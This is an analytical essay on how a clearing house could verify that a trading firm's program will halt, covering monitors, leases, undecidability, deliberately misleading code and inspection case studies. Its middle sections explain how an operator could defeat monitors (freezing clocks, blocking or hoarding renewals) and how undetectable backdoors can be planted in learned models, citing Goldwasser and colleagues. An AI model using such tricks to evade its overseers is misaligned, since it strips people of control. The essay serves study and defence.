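Time limits can have gaps too. In a March 2025 change to the Linux kernel's *bpf* code, Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi replaced one type of loop's limit of 8,388,608 rounds with a time limit of 250 milliseconds. To reduce overhead, the new code reads the clock only once every 65,535 rounds, and the first reading just starts the timer. A loop whose rounds take a millisecond each would therefore run for over two minutes before the limit took effect. Dwivedi acknowledges that a loop can exceed 250 milliseconds, and he leaves a limit on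 the program's total running time for later work. A careful reader of the source could find this gap, but someone who knew only about the 250-millisecond limit could easily be misled.

The counterparty also depends on the verifier being correct. Jia and colleagues found fixes for 22 bugs in the verifier and 18 in helper functions over 2021 and 2022. One bug in each group could make the system hang.

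### Budgets and watchdogs

A platform can also count a program's steps while it runs. Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the same programs, called smart contracts, and agree on the results. Each instruction uses a set amount of a unit called gas. The sender of a transaction states how much gas the transaction may use, and every computer that processes it deducts the gas for each instruction as it runs. Every pass through a loop uses some gas, so the remaining gas is a ranking function for any contract. If the gas runs out, the network stops the transaction and undoes its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

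Wasmtime, a widely used program for running code compiled to the portable WebAssembly format, has a similar mechanism. It can count "fuel" and interrupt the code when none is left. Only one machine keeps this count, and whoever controls that machine can add fuel. Time spent waiting for code outside WebAssembly also uses no fuel unless the operator arranges to count it. A fuel limit on the firm's own machine is therefore much weaker evidence for the clearing house than a gas limit that thousands of strangers enforce.

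A watchdog timer is a clock, often on a separate circuit, that counts down to zero unless the program resets it. Engineers usually set watchdogs to restart a machine that has hung, but the clearing house wants the program to stay off. An endless loop that contains the reset instruction will also keep the timer from ever reaching zero. A watchdog for a promise to stop should start counting when the stop flag is set, ignore resets, and shut the program down at zero without restarting it.

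These mechanisms allow any kind of loop, but they may interrupt a program at a bad moment. Alden explains that the kernel cannot simply kill an eBPF program, because the program may hold locks that other parts of the kernel are waiting for. Jia and colleagues propose that the kernel record the resources each program has acquired, so that trusted code can release them after a timeout. The thesis *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF* suggests letting the program run to its end while skipping all time-consuming operations.

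The main danger for the trading firm is that a timer could stop a work unit after it has bought shares in one market but before it has sold them in another. Ethereum can undo a transaction's changes because they are all in its own records, but the firm can't undo a purchase that an exchange has already carried out.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and halt it. His monitor sees each step just before the program takes it and remembers the earlier steps. It has no information about what the program would do later or in other runs. Any rule it enforces has to meet three conditions:

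- The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the rule forbids a finite run, it also forbids every continuation of that run.
- Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after finitely many steps.

Schneider shows that any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The promise to stop eventually, with no deadline, fails the third condition. No finite record can show that the promise has been broken, so the monitor would never intervene.

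The monitor can still make the program stop by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a limit of 10,000 steps after the flag is set. Every run then satisfies the promise, but the monitor also cuts off a run that would have halted by itself after 10,001 steps. A gas limit involves the same trade-off. Bounded response includes the limit in the promise, so both parties know in advance when the monitor will stop a run.

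Whether a monitor can enforce a deadline depends on whether the deadline is measured in steps or seconds. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but his monitor cannot enforce it, because time passes even after the monitor halts the program, and whoever is waiting keeps waiting. If the rule counts execution steps instead, halting the program also stops the count. The monitor therefore cannot enforce every safety property, even though safety properties are the only kind it enforces.

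Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this more precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time.

A monitor can enforce the first rule by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed, but it can't enforce the second because the violation occurs at a tick, and the monitor can't prevent ticks.

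A promise to stop within ten minutes resembles the first rule if the parties word it as "no work step later than ten minutes after the flag is set". The monitor checks the time and blocks any later step. But a promise to cancel all open orders within ten minutes resembles the second rule, because a monitor that can only halt the program cannot make it cancel anything. The clearing house should therefore ask for another way to cancel orders, perhaps through the exchange, in case the program stops before cancelling them.

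Schneider also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor observes every relevant step. Even if the trading program cannot tamper with the monitor or hide steps from it, the firm can, because it owns the machine that runs both.

### When the platform changes

A program that depends on its platform to halt may lose its guarantee of halting even if nobody edits it. Ethereum contracts could once remove themselves with an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT, which deleted the contract's code and stored data and sent its money to a chosen address. An operator could promise that a contract would destroy itself when some condition was met, and anyone could check the code for the instruction.

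Under Ethereum's *EIP-6780*, the instruction still halts the call in progress and sends the money, but it now deletes the contract's code and data only if the contract was created in the same transaction. EVM Threat Models, a reference site, dates the change to March 2024. Ethereum's developers made it because they planned a new storage format that would scatter each account's data, making it impractical to find and delete all of it.

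The change also applied to existing contracts. Such a contract's code would have been the same in 2023 and 2025, but in 2025 the contract would have remained callable after "destroying" itself. One objection in the forum discussion of *EIP-6780* was that some contracts relied on self-destruction to replace their own code, and that the change could freeze the assets they held. Even under the old rule, destruction was not always final, because an operator could sometimes put new code at a destroyed contract's address.

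An operator can reduce this risk by relying on more basic features. For example, a contract could check a stored "stopped" flag at the start of every call, which would have worked the same before and after the change. The counterparty should also ask which version of the platform the promise assumes, who can change the platform, and how much notice they would give. EIP-6780 warns that later changes may further reduce what SELFDESTRUCT does.

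### Getting the stop signal to the program

A program built to halt when its flag is set will keep running if nothing sets the flag. The firm controls the trading program's network connection, so it can block any message that would set the flag.

Suppose first that the clearing house sends a stop message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. The signature prevents a competitor from stopping the program with a forged message, but the firm can still throw away the real one.

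A second option is for the program to read the firm's losses from an outside data feed signed by the exchange. The firm then cannot alter the figures, but it can block them or replay old ones. The program should therefore check the timestamp on each figure and halt if no fresh one arrives.

A lease permits the program to run only until a stated time, which the clearing house extends by sending signed renewals. If no renewal arrives, the program stops at that time, so a firm that blocks the renewals only makes its own program stop sooner.

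| Method | If the firm blocks the messages | If the network fails by accident | What the clearing house relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stop message | Program keeps running | Program keeps running | Delivery of the message |
| Data feed, with no rule about silence | Program keeps running on old figures | Program keeps running on old figures | Delivery and accuracy of the figures |
| Data feed, with a halt on silence | Program halts | Program halts | Accuracy of the figures and an honest clock |
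| Lease | Program halts | Program halts | An honest clock |

The firm has good reasons to hesitate before accepting a lease. An outage at the clearing house would stop a healthy trading program, and the clearing house could threaten to withhold renewals in an unrelated dispute. A contract could require the clearing house to renew as long as losses stay below the limit, but the firm could enforce it only after a renewal had been withheld.

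### A ten-minute lease

With a lease, the trading program's main loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    if a renewal with a valid signature has arrived:
        expiry = the time stated in the renewal
    if the clock is past expiry:
        halt
    run one work unit
```

Suppose the clearing house sends a renewal every five minutes, and each one lets the program run until ten minutes after it was sent. The renewal sent at 12:00 expires at 12:10. Losses pass the limit at 12:03, so the clearing house sends nothing at 12:05. The program might start a work unit just before 12:10, so if the longest unit takes ten minutes, the program halts by 12:20.

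More generally, let d be the time the clearing house takes to notice the losses, L the length of the lease and W the length of the longest work unit. The program halts within d + L + W of the condition being met. If L and W are both ten minutes, this is twenty minutes plus d. That is slower than setting a flag immediately, which would halt the program in about ten minutes, but the firm can't prolong it by blocking messages. Shorter leases and work units would make the program halt sooner.

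Each renewal must state when it expires. If a renewal granted ten minutes from its arrival, the firm could pass on every second one and save the rest. After a day it would have 144 spare renewals, enough to keep the program running for 24 hours after the clearing house stopped sending them.

The lease also helps when the firm suspends the program. If the firm resumes it a month later, the program finishes at most the work unit it was in, finds that the lease has expired, and halts.

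All of this depends on an accurate clock. If the firm stops the machine's clock at 12:04, the clock never reaches 12:10 and the program keeps trading. Signed messages cannot fully replace the clock. A message signed at 12:05 shows that it is now at least 12:05, but if no later message arrives, the program can't determine whether five minutes or five days have passed.

The lease can avoid this problem by granting a number of work units, such as 500, instead of a length of time. This uses Schneider's distinction between steps and seconds. A false clock then no longer helps the firm, and the clearing house knows how much more work the program can do, but not when it will do that work. The scheme also requires that the firm cannot restore an old copy of the program that still has unused units.

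Someone else can check the lease instead. If the exchange refuses orders that arrive without a current permission, it can rely on its own clock rather than the firm's. The program might still be running, but it could no longer trade there, which may be all the clearing house needs. An outside check is less useful where the computation itself is the concern, as with proposals to put expiring licences on the chips that train AI systems.

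### Whether halting makes other properties checkable

Some researchers also want AI systems to halt so that their alignment can be decided. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suppose that a computable "judge" function can determine whether any output is acceptable for a given input. Even with such a function, by Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether all its outputs would pass. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with known properties, and in particular that the systems should always halt. They claim that if halting is decidable for a system, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable too.

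Their example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, one can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. The claim is correct here as long as the judge also halts, but the check is infeasible even for a short input. A message of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2^8,000 possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is intractable. They suggest 2^80 as a more tractable scale than the number of states of a one-megabit memory, but 2^80 checks would take 38 million years at a billion per second.

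When there is no limit on the size of the input, the claim fails even for programs that always halt. Take any program p with some input i, and define a new program r:

1. Receive a whole number n.
2. Run p on i for at most n steps.
3. If p has halted by then, print "bad". Otherwise, print "good".

The program r halts on every n, since it never simulates more than n steps. But r prints "bad" for some n exactly when p halts on i. A method for deciding whether always-halting programs ever print "bad" would therefore solve the halting problem.

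A fixed limit on the number of steps, the same for all inputs, is a stronger guarantee than halting alone. A program that always stops within T steps can read at most T symbols of its input, so there are only finitely many cases to check, at least for questions about its output alone. Some of the designs that Melo and colleagues propose have such a limit. They point out that a language model running in a loop, as in an AI agent, may run forever even if each call to the model halts, and suggest a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state.

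The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), also proposes rewarding the system for completing its task and subtracting a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting. Unlike a counter that cuts the system off, however, it works only if the system chooses its actions to maximise that score, and they showed that whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers specified is undecidable in general.

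Melo and colleagues have a more practical suggestion that avoids checking every input. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and substitutes a harmless output if the judge rejects it. This depends on the system halting, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. They point out that the hard part is writing the judge. The clearing house could write one for a rule such as "no order above a million dollars", but it would find it much harder to write one that recognises every reckless trade.

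## What reading source code cannot settle

Suppose the firm has disclosed its whole trading program to the clearing house, and its machine runs exactly that program. Reading the code may still not settle whether the program will stop. The answer may depend on an unsolved mathematical problem, the program's author may have written it to mislead, or the behavior that matters may come from data the code loads.

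### A short loop with no known answer

This work unit takes a positive whole number n from each batch:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
```

A short loop halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. Starting from 27, n rises as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 rounds. The Collatz conjecture is that n reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Nobody has proved it or found an exception, and *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as open. A reader can understand every line of this loop without knowing whether it always stops.

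The firm could remove the doubt by making the program refuse starting numbers of 2^68 (about 295 billion billion) or more, because computer searches have confirmed the conjecture for every number below that. But the firm could easily write a similar rule that nobody has tested. As Dos Santos and colleagues recount, John Conway proved in 1972 that for a wider class of such rules, no algorithm can always decide whether a given starting number leads to 1.

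### Every machine with five states

The busy beaver problem shows roughly how small a program can be and still cause this kind of trouble. It concerns Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. A machine with five states and two symbols is a table of ten entries. Each entry either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or is blank, in which case the machine halts.

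S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting. Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, but it took until 2024 to show that no other halting five-state machine runs longer. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq checks all of it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, with help from the language model Claude.

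| How the proof decides the machine | Never halts | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| Short simulation and a search for repeating patterns | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| A closed set of configurations | 6,011,759 | 0 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already decided | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proof | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

A closed set of configurations contains the machine's starting configuration and no halting one, and no step leads out of it, so the machine can never halt. Terminator's safety checker uses a similar argument to show that a program cannot reach an error line.

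The thirteen machines that needed individual proofs are no longer than the others. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Even the record machine is hard to understand fully. Pascal Michel showed that its 47 million steps carry out a simple rule on whole numbers:

- From 3k, go to 5k + 6.
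- From 3k + 1, go to 5k + 9.
- From 3k + 2, halt.

A blank tape corresponds to 0. The rule then gives 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, which has the form 3k + 2, so the machine halts. *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021) lists whether it halts on every input as an open question. The promise to stop has to hold in every round, so it resembles this open question more than the question of whether the machine halts on a blank tape.

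### Antihydra

Some six-state machines cannot be proved to halt or to run forever with present mathematics. At the end of February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,214 undecided six-state machines. By 30 October, its *BB(6)* page listed 608, counting equivalent machines once. The wiki credits much of September's progress to AI solvers.

One of the remaining machines is Antihydra, which contributors singled out in June 2024. Blanchard and colleagues describe it with a rule that starts from x = 8 and replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if the sequence has at some point contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

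A firm could build this question into its trading program with a few extra lines:

```
x = 8, lead = 0
repeat:
    run one work unit
    if x is even:  lead = lead + 2,  x = 3x / 2
    otherwise:     lead = lead - 1,  x = (3x - 1) / 2
    if lead < 0:   loop forever
    if the flag is set:  halt
```

If memory is unlimited and every work unit ends, this program keeps its promise exactly if Antihydra never halts.

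Antihydra almost certainly keeps its lead and never halts. If odd and even numbers came up at random, like heads and tails, the lead would grow by half a point per round on average. The chance of it ever falling one point below its current value would be (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, and the chance of it ever falling L points would be 0.62 to the power L. The current lead, L, is more than a billion, so Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 in 10^224,394,395.

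A clearing house might reasonably accept those odds, since every other part of the arrangement is far more likely to fail. But the sequence is not random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can assign a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt. An operator who picks the rule could also look for one that only seems random.

Understanding a program better does not always settle whether it halts. Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system that found exact arithmetic rules for eleven six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis. The system proved in Lean that each machine halts if and only if its rule reaches a certain kind of configuration, but nobody knows whether any of the eleven halts.

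### Halting that arithmetic cannot prove

Some programs halt on every input although the standard axioms for whole numbers, called Peano arithmetic, are too weak to prove it. The best-known example computes Goodstein sequences:

1. Write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way.
2. Replace every 2 with a 3, then subtract 1.
3. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue in this way until the result is zero.

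Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. His argument amounts to a ranking function whose values are infinite numbers called ordinals. The function replaces every occurrence of the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The starting number 4, which is 2², becomes ω^ω, and 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinal falls at every step, which cannot continue forever because the ordinals are well-founded.

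Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number ends, but not that every such sequence does. A checking tool limited to Peano arithmetic would have to return "unknown" for a work unit that runs a Goodstein sequence on whatever number it receives. This is a fairly mild obstacle, because the firm can supply the argument from ordinals and the clearing house can decide whether to accept it.

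Stronger axioms have limits too. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed a 7,910-state machine of this kind for set theory. Others had found one with 215 states by October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Such a machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the search never ends, but ZF cannot prove that it never ends.

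If the firm used this search instead of the Antihydra rule, the promise would be true as long as ZF is consistent, but no proof from ZF's axioms could confirm it. The clearing house would probably not worry much about this, since anyone who relies on proofs in ZF already assumes that ZF is consistent.

### Code written to mislead

The programs so far are puzzling but do not hide anything. In 2005, Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants had to write a short C program that performed an ordinary task and looked clear and innocent to a reader, but hid harmful behavior.

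The 2015 contest, which the organisers ran with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, closely resembled the clearing house's situation. Entrants had to write software that two countries could use to check each other's warheads under a treaty, with a hidden flaw that would let one side pass off a fake as real. The contest shows that a skilled author can hide a flaw in a short program, but not how often a reviewer would miss it. The judges had an advantage over a counterparty because they knew that every entry contained a trick.

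For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. These were common kinds of mistake, so reviewers would presumably find fewer flaws that a clever author had disguised. A dishonest firm could also keep revising its code until its own reviewers missed the trick.

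In 2003, someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. The lines looked like a routine check but would have let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The developers caught the change because an automatic comparison showed that the copy differed from the master version. A counterparty with only one copy cannot make that comparison.

### Behavior that comes from data

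A program's behavior may also depend on files outside its source code. If the trading program reads its loss limit from a configuration file, changing one number can make the stop condition impossible to reach. The problem is worse if the firm stores its trading rules as scripts in data files, because the disclosed program is then an interpreter, and whether it ever returns to read the flag depends on the script it runs. In both cases, the clearing house can require the firm to disclose these files and treat any change to them as a change to the program.

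Disclosure helps much less with a learned model. Suppose the firm trains a model to recognise disorderly markets, and the program sets the stop flag whenever the model classifies the market as disorderly. The code that runs the model may be a hundred lines of arithmetic, and proving that it halts is easy. But whether the program sets the flag depends on the model's weights, which may be millions of numbers learned in training.

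*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows how a dishonest trainer could exploit this. A backdoor is hidden behavior triggered by a secret change to the input. The firm might place a few odd-looking orders that add the secret pattern to the market data, and the model would classify the market as calm.

One of the paper's two main constructions works for any model and hides a digital signature check inside it. A trainer who holds the secret key can alter an input so that it passes the check, but someone who can only query the model can't find such an input without forging a signature. Someone who reads the code, however, could find the check.

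The other construction works even if the reader has the model's full description, including its weights and training data. It applies to certain algorithms that draw random numbers, called random features, and then fit a simple model on top of them. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but takes the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. The theorem therefore rests on a standard but unproven assumption. It also does not cover the way companies usually train large neural networks.

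*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended the attack to neural networks that the trainer has deliberately scrambled to hide how they work. A counterparty can refuse scrambled networks. Later work has also found partial defences against the attack.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and other colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, with no constant term, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The clearing house picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x is unlikely to work. But this defence needs correct answers with a known mathematical structure, which the answers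 to "is this market disorderly?" probably lack.

The random-features attack also depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers. The clearing house could help choose them and then repeat the training to see whether it gets the same weights. Both this check and the defence for linear functions require running code, which read-only disclosure does not allow.

### Refusing what the reader cannot check

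In practice, the clearing house can publish rules for the programs it will accept and leave the firm to write one that follows them, instead of having to judge whatever program the firm sends. If the program contains the Antihydra counter, the clearing house can tell the firm either to prove that the lead never falls below zero or to delete those lines, without working out for itself what the counter will do. An honest firm would delete them, since it doesn't need them to trade.

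Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took this approach to safety-critical software in *The Power of 10* (2006). His rules forbid recursion and require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a checking tool can easily confirm. If the tool can't confirm the limit, the code breaks the rule, even if the loop would always end. Holzmann exempts loops meant to run forever, such as the trading program's main loop.

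The busy beaver proof shows how much reading this can save. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said decided all but 43 of the five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues say its results were hard to validate because it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. Their own proof is about 37,800 lines long, but a reader who trusts Coq to check the rest needs to check only the 121-line file that contains the main theorem and its definitions.

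A firm that wants to deceive the clearing house then has far fewer ways to do so, because innocent-looking names and comments have no effect on a proof checker. The firm could still choose a theorem that guarantees less than it seems to, such as one stating that the program halts once the flag is set, and hide its trick in the code that sets the flag. The clearing house should therefore write the theorem itself, or at least read it more carefully than anything else.

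Under these rules, a firm with a million lines of old code may have to rewrite much of it, and some programs that do stop will fail the check. The clearing house can insist on the rules only if it can do without the firm, which may not be true of its largest member.

Learned models also remain a problem. Nobody can state precisely what it means to recognise every disorderly market, so there is no theorem to prove. The clearing house can instead limit what the model controls. Ordinary code compares the losses with the limit and sets the flag. The model can set the flag in other cases but can never clear it. A backdoor in the model could then cause an unnecessary halt or suppress one of the extra halts, but it couldn't prevent the halt the firm promised.

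### Whether advanced AI is an exception

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier for sufficiently general AI systems can be all three of sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (fast enough to use). For systems with unlimited inputs, this follows largely from Rice's theorem.

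A counterparty that requires the operator to prove that its program stops gives up completeness, because it will reject some programs that do stop but come without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option as "Inversion of Burden", in which an AI system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. He accepts that checking such proofs can be fast, but objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This loss is modest for an operator that only has to show that its program stops, since it can usually choose a simpler program.

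His argument about finite systems responds to Melo and colleagues, who propose building only finite systems that always halt. He grants that an exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether any single such system is safe. But he argues that a system that changes itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. His argument about this wider guarantee relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete halting run, and some finite structure satisfies that sentence exactly if the machine halts. A method that could tell which sentences hold in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

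Like the undecidability of halting, this leaves room for proofs about particular systems, and such a proof does not have to search every state. Gumbau Mezquita's example of an infeasible search is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. He is right that nobody can work out the best move in all of them, but it takes only a few lines to prove that every game ends:

1. A game ends in a draw, at the latest, when each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.
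2. A game can contain at most 30 captures, because the two kings always remain.
3. It can contain at most 96 pawn moves, because each of the 16 pawns can advance at most six times.
4. These 126 events divide the game into at most 127 stretches of 75 moves, so no game lasts longer than 9,525 moves.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behavior, so it could always miss a violation elsewhere. This is true of a verifier that only tests the system on particular inputs, but not of one that checks a proof about the source code.

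His argument about self-modification raises a more serious difficulty for a counterparty. He proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which assumes that at least one possible change destroys the property. He acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes avoids the result but sacrifices some self-improvement.

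A promise to stop needs only a small restriction of this kind. The promise would still hold if the trading program rewrote its own trading rules every night, as long as the main loop stayed fixed and cut off each work unit after a set number of steps. The firm would also have to prove that the rewritten part cannot change the main loop, the step limit or the flag.

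## What source inspections have shown in practice

Governments and outside researchers have inspected the software of several companies they did not fully trust. Like the clearing house, the inspectors had to judge a program that somebody else writes, changes and runs, though none of these inspections was about a promise to halt.

### Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplies equipment to British phone networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work. An Oversight Board of officials, telecoms executives and a senior Huawei manager reported on it each year.

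Huawei gave inspectors generous access. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff, whose jobs required the same security clearance as the intelligence services. Their building was secure enough that Huawei let them keep all of its source code there. They could analyse the code with their own tools, try to build it, and test products on replicas of customers' networks.

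In 2018 inspectors at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But an earlier review found that programmers had misled readers of the code by redefining the names of safe functions to refer to unsafe ones (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

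The centre had much more trouble showing that the code it inspected was the code in British networks. To do this, it had to build a program in Banbury from the source and show that it was equivalent to the one Huawei shipped.

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the source code |
| 2016 | Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it |
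| 2018 | One product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could deploy that version; work on others was unfinished |
| 2019 | The centre had matched eight product builds |
| 2020 | Eight product builds met the NCSC's requirement, and Huawei promised the same for all network products sold in Britain from December |

Some of Huawei's build tools gave different outputs from the same input, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. The NCSC doubted that the eight successes in 2019 would last, because Huawei had achieved them through a special project rather than its normal process. Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately.

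The centre depended on Huawei to supply the items it inspected. Auditors found that in 2019 Huawei delivered eight of 57 requested items late, and one of these delays held up a review.

Years of access did not make the NCSC trust Huawei's engineering. The Oversight Board offered only "limited assurance" in 2019 and 2020, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in quality. Inspection still helped the NCSC understand the defects fairly well, and without that understanding it could not have offered even limited assurance.

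In July 2020, Britain advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because the NCSC feared that new American sanctions would make future products harder to assess. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced a legal order requiring 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the public had seen no new HCSEC report since 2021.

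### Forged proofs in a Swiss voting system

In early 2019, Swiss Post released the source code of an internet voting system made by the Spanish company Scytl and invited researchers to attack it. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the code. In slides from a later talk, Lewis (2019) says the three decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement and contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy. They were therefore free to publish what they found.

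The system shuffles and re-encrypts the votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server that shuffles them must produce a proof that it has not changed any votes. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed that a dishonest server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

The proof relies on commitments, which are like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number m without revealing it and should be unable to change it later. In simplified form, the commitment is

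C = g^r · h^m,

where g and h are public numbers and r is a random number that the server keeps secret. This is secure only if nobody knows the number x for which h = g^x. But the Swiss code created h by choosing x at random and computing g^x, so whoever ran that code could keep x.

A server that knows x can rewrite the commitment as C = g^(r + xm). It can then claim that C contains m′ instead of m by replacing r with r′ = r + x(m − m′), which leaves C unchanged. For example, if x = 3, r = 5 and m = 2, the exponent is 5 + 3·2 = 11. The server can later claim that m was 3 and r was 2, because 2 + 3·3 is also 11. The same trick works in the real proof, which commits to details of the shuffle rather than to single votes.

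To demonstrate the flaw, Lewis and colleagues published forged proofs in which the votes 2, 2, 3, 7 became 2, 3, 3, 7. To confirm that these proofs passed verification, people needed a running copy of the voting system, which Swiss Post had made available for its test.

About two weeks after the first report, *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019) described a second flaw, in the proofs that the system had decrypted votes correctly. In such a proof, the prover has to answer a challenge it can't predict. So that the verifier doesn't have to send the challenge, the prover computes it from the statement being proved. The Swiss code left part of the statement out of this computation, so a cheating server could calculate the challenge first and then choose the missing part to fit.

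Swiss Post withdrew the system in 2019. According to Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, it bought the rights from Scytl in spring 2020, corrected these flaws, and greatly improved the code and documentation. It then opened the new version to scrutiny, and Cortier and colleagues found that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how several chosen voters had voted. Swiss cantons resumed trials in 2023. Disclosure justifiably reduced trust in the system at first, but it later gave Swiss Post a way to regain some of that trust.

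### Volkswagen's engine software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected official emissions tests and allowed more pollution at other times. Regulators measured the cars' exhaust in a laboratory without examining the software, so they missed the deception. Researchers became suspicious when they measured emissions on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using the device in September 2015.

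*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) then explained how the device operated. Without source code from Volkswagen, the researchers studied firmware, the compiled program that runs on a car's engine computer, and some technical documentation. The program compared the distance a car had travelled since starting with stored curves for the official test cycles. Once the car departed from those curves, the program could switch to settings that polluted more. The documentation called this an acoustic function, so someone who read only the name would probably have overlooked it.

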